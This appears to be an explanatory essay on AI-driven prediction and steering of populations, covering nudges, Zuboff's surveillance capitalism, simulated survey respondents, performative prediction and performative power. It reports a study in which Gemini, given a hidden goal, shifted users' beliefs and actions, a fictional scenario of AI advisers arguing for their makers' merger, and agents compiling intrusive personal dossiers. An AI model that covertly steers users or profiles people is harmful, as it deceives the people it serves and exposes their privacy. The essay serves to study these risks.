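# Control of populations through AI prediction and steering, and personal AI as a counterweight

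## What does it mean to control people by prediction and steering rather than force?

Digital services have given rulers and sellers another way to influence what people do. A company or government that runs the services people use to read, shop, travel and talk can record what each person does, predict what they will do next, and change what the service shows them to make one choice more likely. Some scholars and engineers fear that an organisation with enough data and good enough artificial intelligence could use this method to keep power with little open force. Others think they overestimate how much anyone can influence a population this way.

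In this debate, prediction means estimating from data what a person or group will do, believe or choose. Steering means changing what people do or believe without force or threat, by adjusting their information, options or defaults (the settings that apply when someone chooses nothing). The operator is whoever does the predicting and steering.

### Six ways of changing what someone does

Suppose a town council wants fewer cars in its centre on Saturdays, and a resident called Maria usually drives in to shop. The council can use force by closing the road with steel bollards, so that Maria cannot drive in even if she wants to. It can threaten her with a fine, which leaves the road open but makes driving expensive. It can pay her, say with five euros of credit for each Saturday bus trip. It can persuade her by publishing journey times in which the bus is ten minutes faster, which she can check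 against her own watch and reject. It can manipulate her by announcing that the car parks are full when they are half empty. Or it can steer her with a travel app that lists the bus first, preselects a bus ticket and puts the driving route behind an extra tap. Maria is then still free to drive and nobody has told her anything false, but she may well take the bus.

Philosophers call both force and threats coercion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes coercion as forcibly restricting a person's choices. In the study's account, rational persuasion openly offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The study counts manipulation as a kind of persuasion,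 but it is clearer to keep the two apart, as Noggle (2021) does in *Manipulation in politics*, and to reserve "persuasion" for reasons that a person can inspect and reject.

Steering is harder to classify. The council's app is an example of what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein named a nudge, a subtle and non-coercive influence on how people choose. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) finds no consensus on whether nudges manipulate. Defenders point out that something has to come first on the screen. Similarly, a surgeon has to describe an operation by either its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, though some evidence suggests that more patients agree when they hear the survival rate. The encyclopedia entry responds that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but that this does not permit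 anyone to bump a rival out of the door on purpose.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions. That would cover the app if Maria had no easy way of learning that the council arranged the list to suit itself. The definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss but are commonly called manipulative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the boundary between manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious among researchers. Sometimes the act alone doesn't show which it is. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent prompts its user to stand up. The prompt serves the user if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitation if it is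 mainly meant to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule.

An operator has practical reasons to prefer steering to force. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) notes that studies of AI influence on humans commonly classify it by how aware the target is of the attempt and how much freedom of decision the target keeps. A roadblock visibly restricts Maria's freedom, so she can complain, sue or vote the council out. The reordered screen leaves all her options available, so she has little to object to.

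### The loop, and who could run it

The council does not have to guess which screen works. It can find out by repeating four steps.

1. Observe people. The app records when Maria searches, what she taps and whether she ends up on a bus.
2. Predict their responses. From the records of thousands of travellers, the council's software estimates how likely Maria is to take the bus under each version of the screen: bus first, a discount, a warning about traffic.
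3. Change what they see or what they can have. Maria gets the version with the highest estimate.
4. Measure the result and adjust. If she drives anyway, the estimate for people like her goes down and the software tries something else next week.

Let x stand for what the operator knows about a person, a for a version of the screen, and y for the behaviour the operator wants. At the second step the operator estimates P(y | x, a), the probability of y for a person with record x who sees version a. At the third it picks the a that maximises this probability, and the fourth supplies a new data point for the next round. The operator has to know how Maria's behaviour would change under each version, so even an accurate forecast that she will drive on Saturday is not enough. Learning how she would respond usually takes experiments as well as records.

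Any organisation that supplies or filters people's information could run this loop. A government can own information services or give orders to their owners. A platform such as Facebook or YouTube controls a recommender system, the software that chooses and ranks the posts or videos a person sees. An AI company controls the assistant that answers people's questions. A few executives or officials with access to the settings might also run the loop without their colleagues' knowledge.

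Power becomes concentrated when fewer people make the important decisions and everyone else loses the means to check or replace them, such as elections, courts, a free press, strikes or the option of buying elsewhere. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how AI could bring this about. Small groups could use AI workforces to seize institutions, or grow rich enough to ignore them. They could also benefit from what the profile calls epistemic interference, the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. Steering is one form of this. In the profile's fictional scenario, citizens ask their AI advisers about a merger between the two leading AI companies. The advisers, which run on those companies' own models, argue persuasively that the merger serves the nation.

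80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference the least studied of these dynamics and doubts that it would be enough on its own. It grants that human defences against persuasion may already be quite good, and that commercial competition may keep capable AI in many hands. It also argues that a faction matters more than it used to because, as AI replaces staff, a very small number of people could direct an organisation that once needed the cooperation of thousands.

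### Where the idea came from

In a 1949 letter to George Orwell, excerpted on Gizmodo, Aldous Huxley predicted that rulers would find infant conditioning and drug-assisted hypnosis more efficient than "clubs and prisons". In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) compared the society in Orwell's *1984*, which is controlled almost entirely by punishment and the fear of it, with the one in his own novel, where the government mostly rewards the behaviour it wants. He argued that punishment stops an act for a time without permanently reducing the tendency to repeat it, and that it has damaging side effects.

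Huxley was drawing on the study of animal behaviour, in which the American psychologist B. F. Skinner was a leading figure. Skinner worked on operant conditioning, in which an act becomes more frequent because a certain kind of consequence, called a reinforcer, follows it. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) applied this to politics. People under threat try to escape or to attack whoever threatens them, so control by punishment produces opposition that control by reward usually avoids. A government that raises money by lottery takes as much from its citizens as it would by a tax, but citizens don't emigrate or vote it out over a lottery. Skinner concluded that feeling free is an unreliable guide to whether someone else is in control, and that a système of slavery designed too well to breed revolt is "the real threat". He still wanted societies to plan behaviour for good ends,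 and *Time* reported that this caused alarm and anger.

Some of these expectations proved wrong. Hypnosis did not become a tool of government, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the popular picture of hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal advertising wildly exaggerated. Huxley and Skinner also had no way to watch a whole population and reward each member separately.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google and the main author of the programming library Keras, argued in March 2018 that social media had provided a way to control people by prediction and steering. He was responding to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had improperly acquired information on about 50 million Facebook users. This kind of control worried him more than the loss of privacy. As VentureBeat reported, his Twitter thread warned of algorithms with a complete view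 of what people do and believe and complete control of the information they consume. A service with both can optimise human behaviour by trying an input, seeing the reaction and trying again. He added that none of this required very advanced AI.

François Chollet described the mechanism in more detail in a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Suppose a user posts a political opinion. A controller can strengthen the belief by showing the post to people who will approve of it. To make the user drop the opinion, the controller can instead show the post to opponents, whose attacks make the user hesitate next time. This is Skinner's reinforcement, with other users unknowingly delivering the rewards and punishments. Chollet said that the algorithms of the time had no explicit political goal and only maximised engagement, such as clicks and reactions. He feared that a totalitarian government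 could take them over and give them a political goal.

Chollet worked at Google, which left him open to criticism. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) reports that the journalist Glenn Greenwald retorted that Google also exploited AI with very little transparency, and that Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, thought search engines were not entirely innocent either. Chollet replied that only Facebook had an opaque news feed as its product. The exchange did not address the main difficulty, which is that neither his argument about what such a service could attempt nor his comparison of the mind to a program full of security holes shows how much people would actually be influenced.

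In the interview, Chollet proposed as a remedy that users choose what the algorithm maximises, for example how fast they learn about a subject instead of how long they stay. They could also switch to a different algorithm if the first seemed to be manipulating them. He did not want companies to steer people even with good intentions, which he considered a totalitarian way of thinking. Fridman objected that a setting labelled "learning" would still depend on somebody's decisions about what counts as learning. Chollet treated this as mostly a problem of interface design, though he conceded that his proposal would probably never happen.

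Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, reached a similar view through the economics of the industry. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (Zuboff, 2019) begins with Google, which at first used its search records only to improve search. After the dot-com crash it began using them to match advertisements to users, and its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for data beyond what a company needs to improve its service. Companies turn this surplus into "prediction products", which estimate what people will do now, soon and later, and sell them to advertisers, insurers and other businesses with a financial stake in that behaviour.

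Competition then pushes the sellers to influence behaviour as well as predict it. More data improve a forecast, and more varied data improve it further, but the most reliable way to predict what people will do is to get them to do it. In *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, an interview for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Zuboff reports that data scientists call this the shift from "monitoring" to "actuation". One example is the game Pokémon Go, which led players towards restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits. Another is a lender or insurer that shuts off a car's engine when a payment is late, although that is closer to force than to steering.

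Zuboff calls the resulting power instrumentarian, meaning the power to know and shape people's behaviour for the ends of others through networked devices and services. She argues that a totalitarian party uses terror to make people believe, while an instrumentarian company is indifferent to what people believe as long as they act as forecast. Critics dispute how much influence the companies have, and some of Zuboff's evidence comes from people in the business, who gain if clients believe in their methods. For instance, the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain said his company's techniques make people act, "even if it's just five percent of people".

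### How researchers measure effects

An experiment can test the drugstore claim. Testing it means comparing what customers did with what they would have done without the company's prompts, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can estimate the difference with a randomised trial. They randomly assign people to a treatment group, which gets the message or altered feed, or to a control group, which does not. Since the groups differ only by chance and the treatment, any difference in behaviour too large to be luck was caused by the treatment. A field experiment makes this comparison in people's ordinary lives, for example in their own feeds during an election, whereas participants in a survey or laboratory know they are being studied and may pay more attention than usual.

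For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers report the difference in percentage points. If 40% of the control group and 45% of the treatment group take the bus, the effect is 5 percentage points. (It is also a relative rise of 12.5%, which sounds larger.) For opinions on a scale they often divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average:

effect = (average in treatment group − average in control group) / standard deviation

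If support for a policy averages 50 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a shift to 54 is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average treated person would then support the policy more than about 58% of the control group do, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Detecting small effects requires very large trials. Researchers need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 51% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Few academic teams can recruit that many people, but a large platform has that many users every day, so its operator can detect and refine effects that outsiders would miss. Performative power is computer scientists' term for the largest average change in a population that an operator can cause by changing its algorithm.

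The measured effect also depends on what the control group gets. In the DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view on a question of policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal, or read static information cards. Afterwards they rated their view again and decided whether to commit to an action, which in one task involved money. The model changed beliefs and behaviour. But the cards were slanted too, so the comparison measures only what the conversation added to one-sided reading, not its whole effect. The researchers call their measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy, because a participant may have moved in response to a good argument or to a trick. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently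 predict whether it succeeded. Participants gave their new ratings straight after the chat, so the results do not show whether the change would last a month.

### What the threat depends on

The fear that an operator could hold power mainly by steering rests on four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. The first is that the operator can predict people, individually or in groups, well enough to tell which change will influence them. The second is that steering works on behaviour that matters for power, such as voting, protesting or exposing an official's crime, and not just on purchases. The third is that the control can last through economic crises, quarrels among the rulers and the suspicion that grows once people notice it. The fourth is that defences will fail. These include rival sources of information, courts and elections, and perhaps a personal AI, meaning an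 AI system that acts for one person by filtering, checking or explaining the information they receive.

In a lesser version of the threat, an operator tips one close election with a small, temporary shift in votes. The operator does not need lasting control over opinion if the winner can then change the rules for the next election.

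## How well can AI predict what people will do?

Predicting people covers three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. An operator may want to infer a trait, such as whether Maria is cautious or short of money. It may want to forecast what one person will do, such as whether Maria will drive into town this Saturday. Or it may want to forecast a group's average response, such as how many more travellers will take the bus if the app lists it first. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others.

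### Why a crowd is easier to forecast than a person

Suppose that 10,000 residents use the council's app, and that on a given Saturday each independently has a 30% chance of taking the bus and otherwise drives. The council's best guess about each resident, including Maria, is that they will drive, and it is right 70% of the time. But the council can predict the total quite well. It can expect 10,000 × 0.3 = 3,000 bus passengers, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 46. On 95% of Saturdays the number will be within about 90 of 3,000, because individual differences from the average largely cancel out.

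Now the council lists the bus first, and everyone's chance of taking it rises to 35%. The best guess about Maria is still that she will drive, but it is now right only 65% of the time. Forecasts of individuals have become less accurate, yet the council can count on roughly 500 extra passengers without knowing who they will be.

The errors cancel only if they are independent. A storm can keep everyone at home at once, and a mistake in the council's model may shift its estimates for all residents in the same direction. Adding more residents does not remove either kind of error. The example also assumes the council already knows the 5-point effect, which in practice is what it most needs to find out. If the council chooses a different screen for each resident, it again faces much of the difficulty of predicting individuals.

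### Inferring traits and secrets

Trait inference has the longest record. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used people's Facebook likes to estimate their scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The computer's estimates correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own questionnaires, compared with 0.49 for a Facebook friend's judgements. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.) The result became famous during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but knowing that someone is extraverted is not enough to predict how they will vote.

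A chatbot can ask people questions as well as analyze the data they leave behind. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), people talked with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. When the chatbot tried to draw out personality, its estimates correlated at 0.44 on average with users' actual scores, or about a fifth of the variation between people. When it behaved like an ordinary assistant, the correlation fell to 0.12, or little more than 1% of the variation. Users found the probing conversations just as natural and pleasant as those with a version that put more weight on natural chat. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a company that stores years of conversations has far more data to work with. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) describes a study in which chatbots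 built to extract data led users to reveal up to 12.5 times as much about themselves.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a guessing game in which a questioner tries to infer a personal fact that someone is keeping secret. The game covered 5,060 conversations and 35 models. It is part of a two-year programme with more than 80,000 participants, which the institute reviews in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). A machine does not need to be very accurate to outperform people at such tasks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a test of language models as lie detectors, puts people's accuracy at telling lies from truth at about 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

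An operator can often profile a person without any conversation, by searching for information about them. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an AI agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online (*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, 2026). On intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, AI agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), reports a cost of $16 for the agents and nearly $300 for the investigators, and about $100 for a full dossier. The 89 volunteers who read their whole dossier rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 80% found at least one item that shocked them. In one case the agent exposed an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships, and in another it worked out a home address from the name of a family's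 email domain.

Volunteers could rate only what the agent had written, so the score shows little about what the agent missed. A dossier is also a record of the past. A hidden affair is more useful for blackmail, which works by threat, than for steering. But more people are now worth investigating. At $100 each, dossiers on a million people would cost a government $100 million, whereas Paleka and colleagues' participants estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to compile one.

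### Forecasting one person

The best-known test of long-range forecasting went badly for the forecasters. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 research teams received data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of variables collected from a child's birth to the age of nine. They had to predict six outcomes at fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been through an eviction. The organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had held back:

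R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it was always right. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. Illness, divorce, a new teacher or a lost job can affect the outcome during the six years, and none of these events are in the data when the forecaster makes the prediction.

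People's opinions a few weeks ahead are much easier to predict. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewed each of them for two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. They repeated the survey and games two weeks later. In the paper's latest revision, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, what each person had said, except the answers it was to predict, and told it to respond as that person.

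| Method of prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Same answer for everyone (commonest answer; average choice) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Claude with age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Claude with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 0.24 |
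| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

An earlier version of this study became known for a score of 85%, which was the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency over two weeks. This adjustment is fair, since nobody can expect a model to match people better than they match themselves. On the same scale, the best Claude simulation now scores 92%. But a program that gives everyone the most common answer would score 75%, so most of the headline number requires no knowledge of the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency a method closes. Demographic facts close about 5% of the gap, and the interview and survey together close about 67%.

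That is still a substantial result, and it doesn't take much data. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes of talk, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Boosted decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, reached 72.6%, but they had to learn from other participants' answers to the question being predicted, whereas a language model can attempt a question that nobody has been asked.

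The games are closer to what an operator would want to forecast, because the players had something at stake. Personal detail didn't help here. No version of Claude predicted people's choices reliably better than the average choice did, and the simulated players chose the profitable option more often than the real ones. The trained model's lower error came mostly from giving nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people profess but not how far they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Three of them co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, so they had no commercial reason to look for this failure.

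A platform would use its records of what people did rather than interviews. Park and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that a model with a log of someone's everyday computer use can predict that person's later behaviour accurately and give a good indication of when its predictions might be wrong. Their results may therefore underestimate how well a large operator can predict habits, but they leave open how well it could predict choices that people rarely face.

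Results have been weaker for "digital twins", language models set up to answer as particular people. Tianyi Peng and colleagues built twins from each person's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only about 0.2 on average. Correlation is a stricter measure than the share of matching answers, because a twin gets no credit for giving the answer nearly everyone gives. Park and colleagues reproduced one problem Peng's team had reported, that a simulation of a person can agree more with a generic simulation, given no information about anyone, than with that person. Their simulations built from demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time. Simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed more with the person (73%) than with the generic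 simulation (64%).

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They built it by training a general language model on more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 laboratory psychology experiments, such as gambling and memory tasks. They then tested it on people who were not in the training data, scoring it by the probability it gave to the choices those people made. Centaur beat the original language model and, in nearly every experiment, the mathematical models psychologists had designed for that task. But Centaur's prediction problem is easier than the council's, because it is given a person's earlier choices and predicts which of a few buttons they will press next. Results outside the laboratory are weaker. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports real but modest skill at forecasting people's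 reactions on social media.

### Trying out interventions on simulated people

An operator may not need good forecasts of individuals if it can simulate a population and see how the whole responds. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, argue that this would be a new instrument of control. The operator would build a simulated workplace or voting district from programs that each stand in for a user, test one strategy after another on it, and then use the best on real people. A failed attempt on software has little consequence and gives nobody a reason to complain. Chaudhary and Penn point to Meta's program Cicero as proof that the parts can work together. Cicero plays the negotiation game Diplomacy at human level by modelling what the other players intend and writing messages to them. However, Diplomacy has fixed rules, and what the players are trying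 to win is known from the start.

Researchers already test policies on simulated people. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadians judge their country's AI strategy, lists earlier studies, including one that tested a universal basic income on more than 10,000 simulated people and one that tested ways to reduce vaccine hesitancy. In the vaccine study, some of the simulated people acted inconsistently with the demographic profiles they were given.

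The best evidence that rehearsal could work comes from forecasts of experiments. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as people in each treatment and control group would, and used the difference between the groups' answers as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, at least as well as those of human forecasters, and were also accurate for unpublished studies. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts of one large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the earlier GPT-3.5. Training on past experiments improves predictions further.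 In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and report a 36% better match to the spread of people's answers in studies left out of the training data.

Simulations can correlate closely with real results and still greatly overstate the size of effects. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the effects on simulated people correlated at 0.92 with the effects on real ones, but were larger by a median factor of 4.9. When the simulations used only demographic facts, the factor was 8.2. At a factor of 4.9, an operator who saw a policy's support rise by 0.25 standard deviations in a simulation might get a rise of 0.05 in reality. The average treated person would then support the policy more than 52% of the control group do, rather than the predicted 60%. One of the five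 experiments tested whether dehumanising people makes others more willing to harm them, and found no detectable effect on the human participants. Simulations based on demographics showed a significant increase in willingness, those based on surveys showed a significant decrease, and those based on interviews correctly showed no effect.

The operator may care only about which message works best, and for that the ranking of effects matters more than their size. But the effects in these experiments ranged from 0.04 to 0.90 standard deviations, and it is easier to tell a strong treatment from a weak one than to choose between two similar versions of the same advertisement. Five experiments are also too few to draw a firm conclusion.

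Personalised steering needs something harder still, which is to know how an effect depends on circumstances or on the person. Statisticians call this an interaction. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt by Cui and colleagues to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In another test, which *Simulating Public Opinion* describes, GPT-4 picked the right outcome for roughly 78% of 319 published field experiments, but did worse on studies about gender or outside Western countries. A government that bought such a system abroad might therefore find it least reliable on its own citizens. (Whether messages fitted to personal data persuade better is a separate matter, which depends on experiments with real audiences.)

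Simulated people also vary less than real people, and their attitudes follow political ideology too closely. In Park and colleagues' demographic simulations, the spread of answers was 70% of the real spread, and attitudes correlated with ideology at 0.57 on average, compared with 0.26 among real people. When the simulations used interviews and surveys, the spread rose to 87% and the correlation fell to 0.38. A ruler who relied on such a model would underestimate the number of people with unusual combinations of views, such as loyal party members who are furious about one local issue. Those may be the people who start unexpected protests.

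AI also has difficulty with new questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of simulated answers that would have to move to another option to match the real results. On held-back questions from the kind of survey the system had trained on, the error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model that used demographics. On new questions, the error was 4.7%, while the comparison figures were 3.7% and 3.3%. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a review of the practice as a whole, concludes that simulated participants sometimes approximate real ones but are unreliable.

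Even a model that forecasts everyday behaviour almost perfectly can be wrong about the effect of an intervention. Suppose a council's travel app lists the bus first for people who rode it the week before, and the car first for everyone else. In the first group 80% take the bus, compared with 10% in the second. A model trained on these records will learn that people who see the bus first usually take it, and its forecasts will be excellent while the app stays the same. If the council then lists the bus first for everyone, the model will predict that 80% of them will ride. But the order of the list mostly reflected existing habits, so habitual drivers may keep driving.

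A large platform can catch such a mistake by running a real trial of whatever looked best in simulation. A government cannot as easily test the decisions its survival may depend on. A ruler can try a hundred wordings of a tax notice on small groups, but cannot run a trial of a banking collapse or a split in the army, and past records contain few examples for a model to learn from.

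## How does prediction become the power to steer?

When the council's travel app lists the bus first for people who will probably ride it, the forecast affects the behaviour it predicts. The software predicts that Maria will take the bus, so it puts the bus at the top of her screen, which may lead her to take it. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. They borrowed "performative" from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that performs an act instead of describing one, such as "I apologise".

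### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Some forecasts make themselves come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, the repayments become harder to afford, and the applicant defaults. In a hospital, doctors may withdraw treatment from a patient because a model predicts a high probability of death, and the patient then dies.

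Other forecasts become wrong because people act on them. If a navigation service tells thousands of people leaving a concert that a side road is the fastest way home, they will fill the road and slow it down. Sometimes forecasters want their predictions to fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them do so.

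The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023) how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954. Suppose a newspaper predicts a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters like to back a winner, so the real share is 30% plus half the predicted share. A prediction of 40% then produces a result of 50%, but a prediction of 60% comes true. The three economists showed that at least one accurate prediction exists whenever a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the result. If there are several, a forecaster who knows them can choose which one comes true.

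### Learning and steering

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning, where most theory had assumed that a model has no effect on the data it will meet. Let φ be the model an operator uses now and θ a new model that might replace it. D(φ) stands for how people behave under the current model, and D(θ) for how they would behave under the new one. Loss(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on people who behave as in D. The error the operator will get from the new model is then

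Loss(θ, D(θ)) = Loss(θ, D(φ)) + [Loss(θ, D(θ)) − Loss(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right is the learning term, which is low if the new model fits people as they behave today. The bracket is the steering term, which is the change in error caused by people behaving differently once the new model is in use. The equation is true by definition, but it separates two ways of becoming good at prediction.

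Suppose a video service offers every visitor two clips, A and B, and predicts which one they will play. When the clips appear in random order, 60% of visitors play A, so a service that always predicts A is wrong 40% of the time. The service then starts putting the predicted clip at the top of the page, and the share who play A rises to 90%. It still predicts A for everyone, but it is now wrong only 10% of the time. The learning term, which is the error before steering, is 40%, and the steering term, which is the change in error caused by steering, is −30 percentage points. The service has learned nothing new about any visitor. To reach the same error rate without steering, it would have had to identify most of the visitors who would play B.

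A service can therefore build a good forecasting record by influencing people as well as by understanding them. Outsiders who see only the service's records cannot tell which it did, because the records show only that nine in ten visitors play A and that the service predicted this.

The operator can be misled too. Suppose the service had started by predicting B and putting B first, and 70% of visitors had then played B. If its engineers retrained the model on those records, they would find that B is the more popular clip and keep the prediction. Researchers call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the behaviour it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber. But predicting A would have cut the error from 30% to 10%. Researchers call the model with the lowest error after people have reacted performatively optimal, and retraining alone may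 never find it. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, repeated retraining usually reaches a stable model quickly if people's reactions are smooth enough, whereas finding the optimal one generally requires exploring how people react to many models. This gives the advantage to the operator with the most room to experiment.

The operator could minimise lost revenue or protest attendance instead of prediction error, and the split between learning and steering would still apply. This formalises Zuboff's argument that companies which sell predictions will end up influencing behaviour, but it doesn't establish how large the steering term can get.

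### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of that size:

P = sup over f in F of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what that person would do if the operator made the change f. The function dist measures how different the two are, E averages over chance, and the sum runs over all N people. F is the set of changes the operator could make, and "sup" takes the largest average effect among those changes.

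In the clips example, let z be 1 for someone who plays A and 0 for someone who plays B. If the new ranking switches 30% of visitors from B to A and none from A to B, the average change is 0.3. P is then at least 0.3, since something else the operator could do might switch more people. Switches in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If an operator gets 10% of people to switch from A to B and another 10% to switch from B to A, the totals stay the same, but a fifth of the population has changed its behaviour.

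An investigator measuring performative power has to choose the population, the behaviour and the set of changes to consider. A platform may have great power over what people click but very little over how they vote. This power is not necessarily harmful. A search engine uses it to benefit users when it moves a fraudulent shop down the page.

Hardt and colleagues then proved that performative power limits what an operator can gain by steering. Let θ_SL be the model that ordinary learning from current records would produce, and θ_PO the performatively optimal one. Writing PR for a model's error after people have reacted to it,

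PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4 × L_z × P

where L_z is the most that the error can change when behaviour changes by one unit. The proof is short. Every change the operator could make leaves people within an average distance P of their present behaviour, so any two possible outcomes are at most 2P apart. Moving from one to the other can change a given model's error by at most 2 × L_z × P. Comparing the two models takes two such moves, which gives the factor of 4.

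With L_z = 1 and P = 0.01, an operator could reduce its error by at most 4 percentage points through steering, so it might as well rely on learning alone. With P = 0.3, as in the clips example, the limit is 120 percentage points, which rules out nothing. The limit is therefore informative mainly about weak operators. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm without performative power to a price-taker in economics, which has to accept the market price.

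### What sets the ceiling

To find out where this power comes from, Hardt and colleagues studied a simplified market in which people adapt to an algorithm because they want something from it. Video makers, for instance, change their videos so that a platform will promote them. Each maker puts no more into changing a video than Δγ, the value of being promoted (γ) minus the value of the best alternative, the outside option. If the outside option is worth more than being promoted, Δγ is zero.

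Personalisation increases the platform's power in this market. Suppose three creators make videos of 4, 8 and 13 minutes, and each would add up to five minutes to get promoted. If the platform promotes only videos of at least nine minutes, the first creator adds five minutes, the second adds one and the third adds none, an average of two. No other single minimum does better. But if the platform knows each creator, it can set personal minimums of 9, 13 and 18 minutes, and all three add five. Hardt and colleagues proved that, in general, a firm that can fit its rule to each individual has the maximum power, because it can push everyone as far as they are willing to go.

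How far people are willing to go depends on the alternative. For a single firm with no direct competitor, the result is

P ≤ 2 × L × Δγ

where L is the largest change in the measured behaviour that one unit of cost can buy. The factor of 2 covers people who have already gone as far as they will in one direction and whom a new rule sends equally far in the other.

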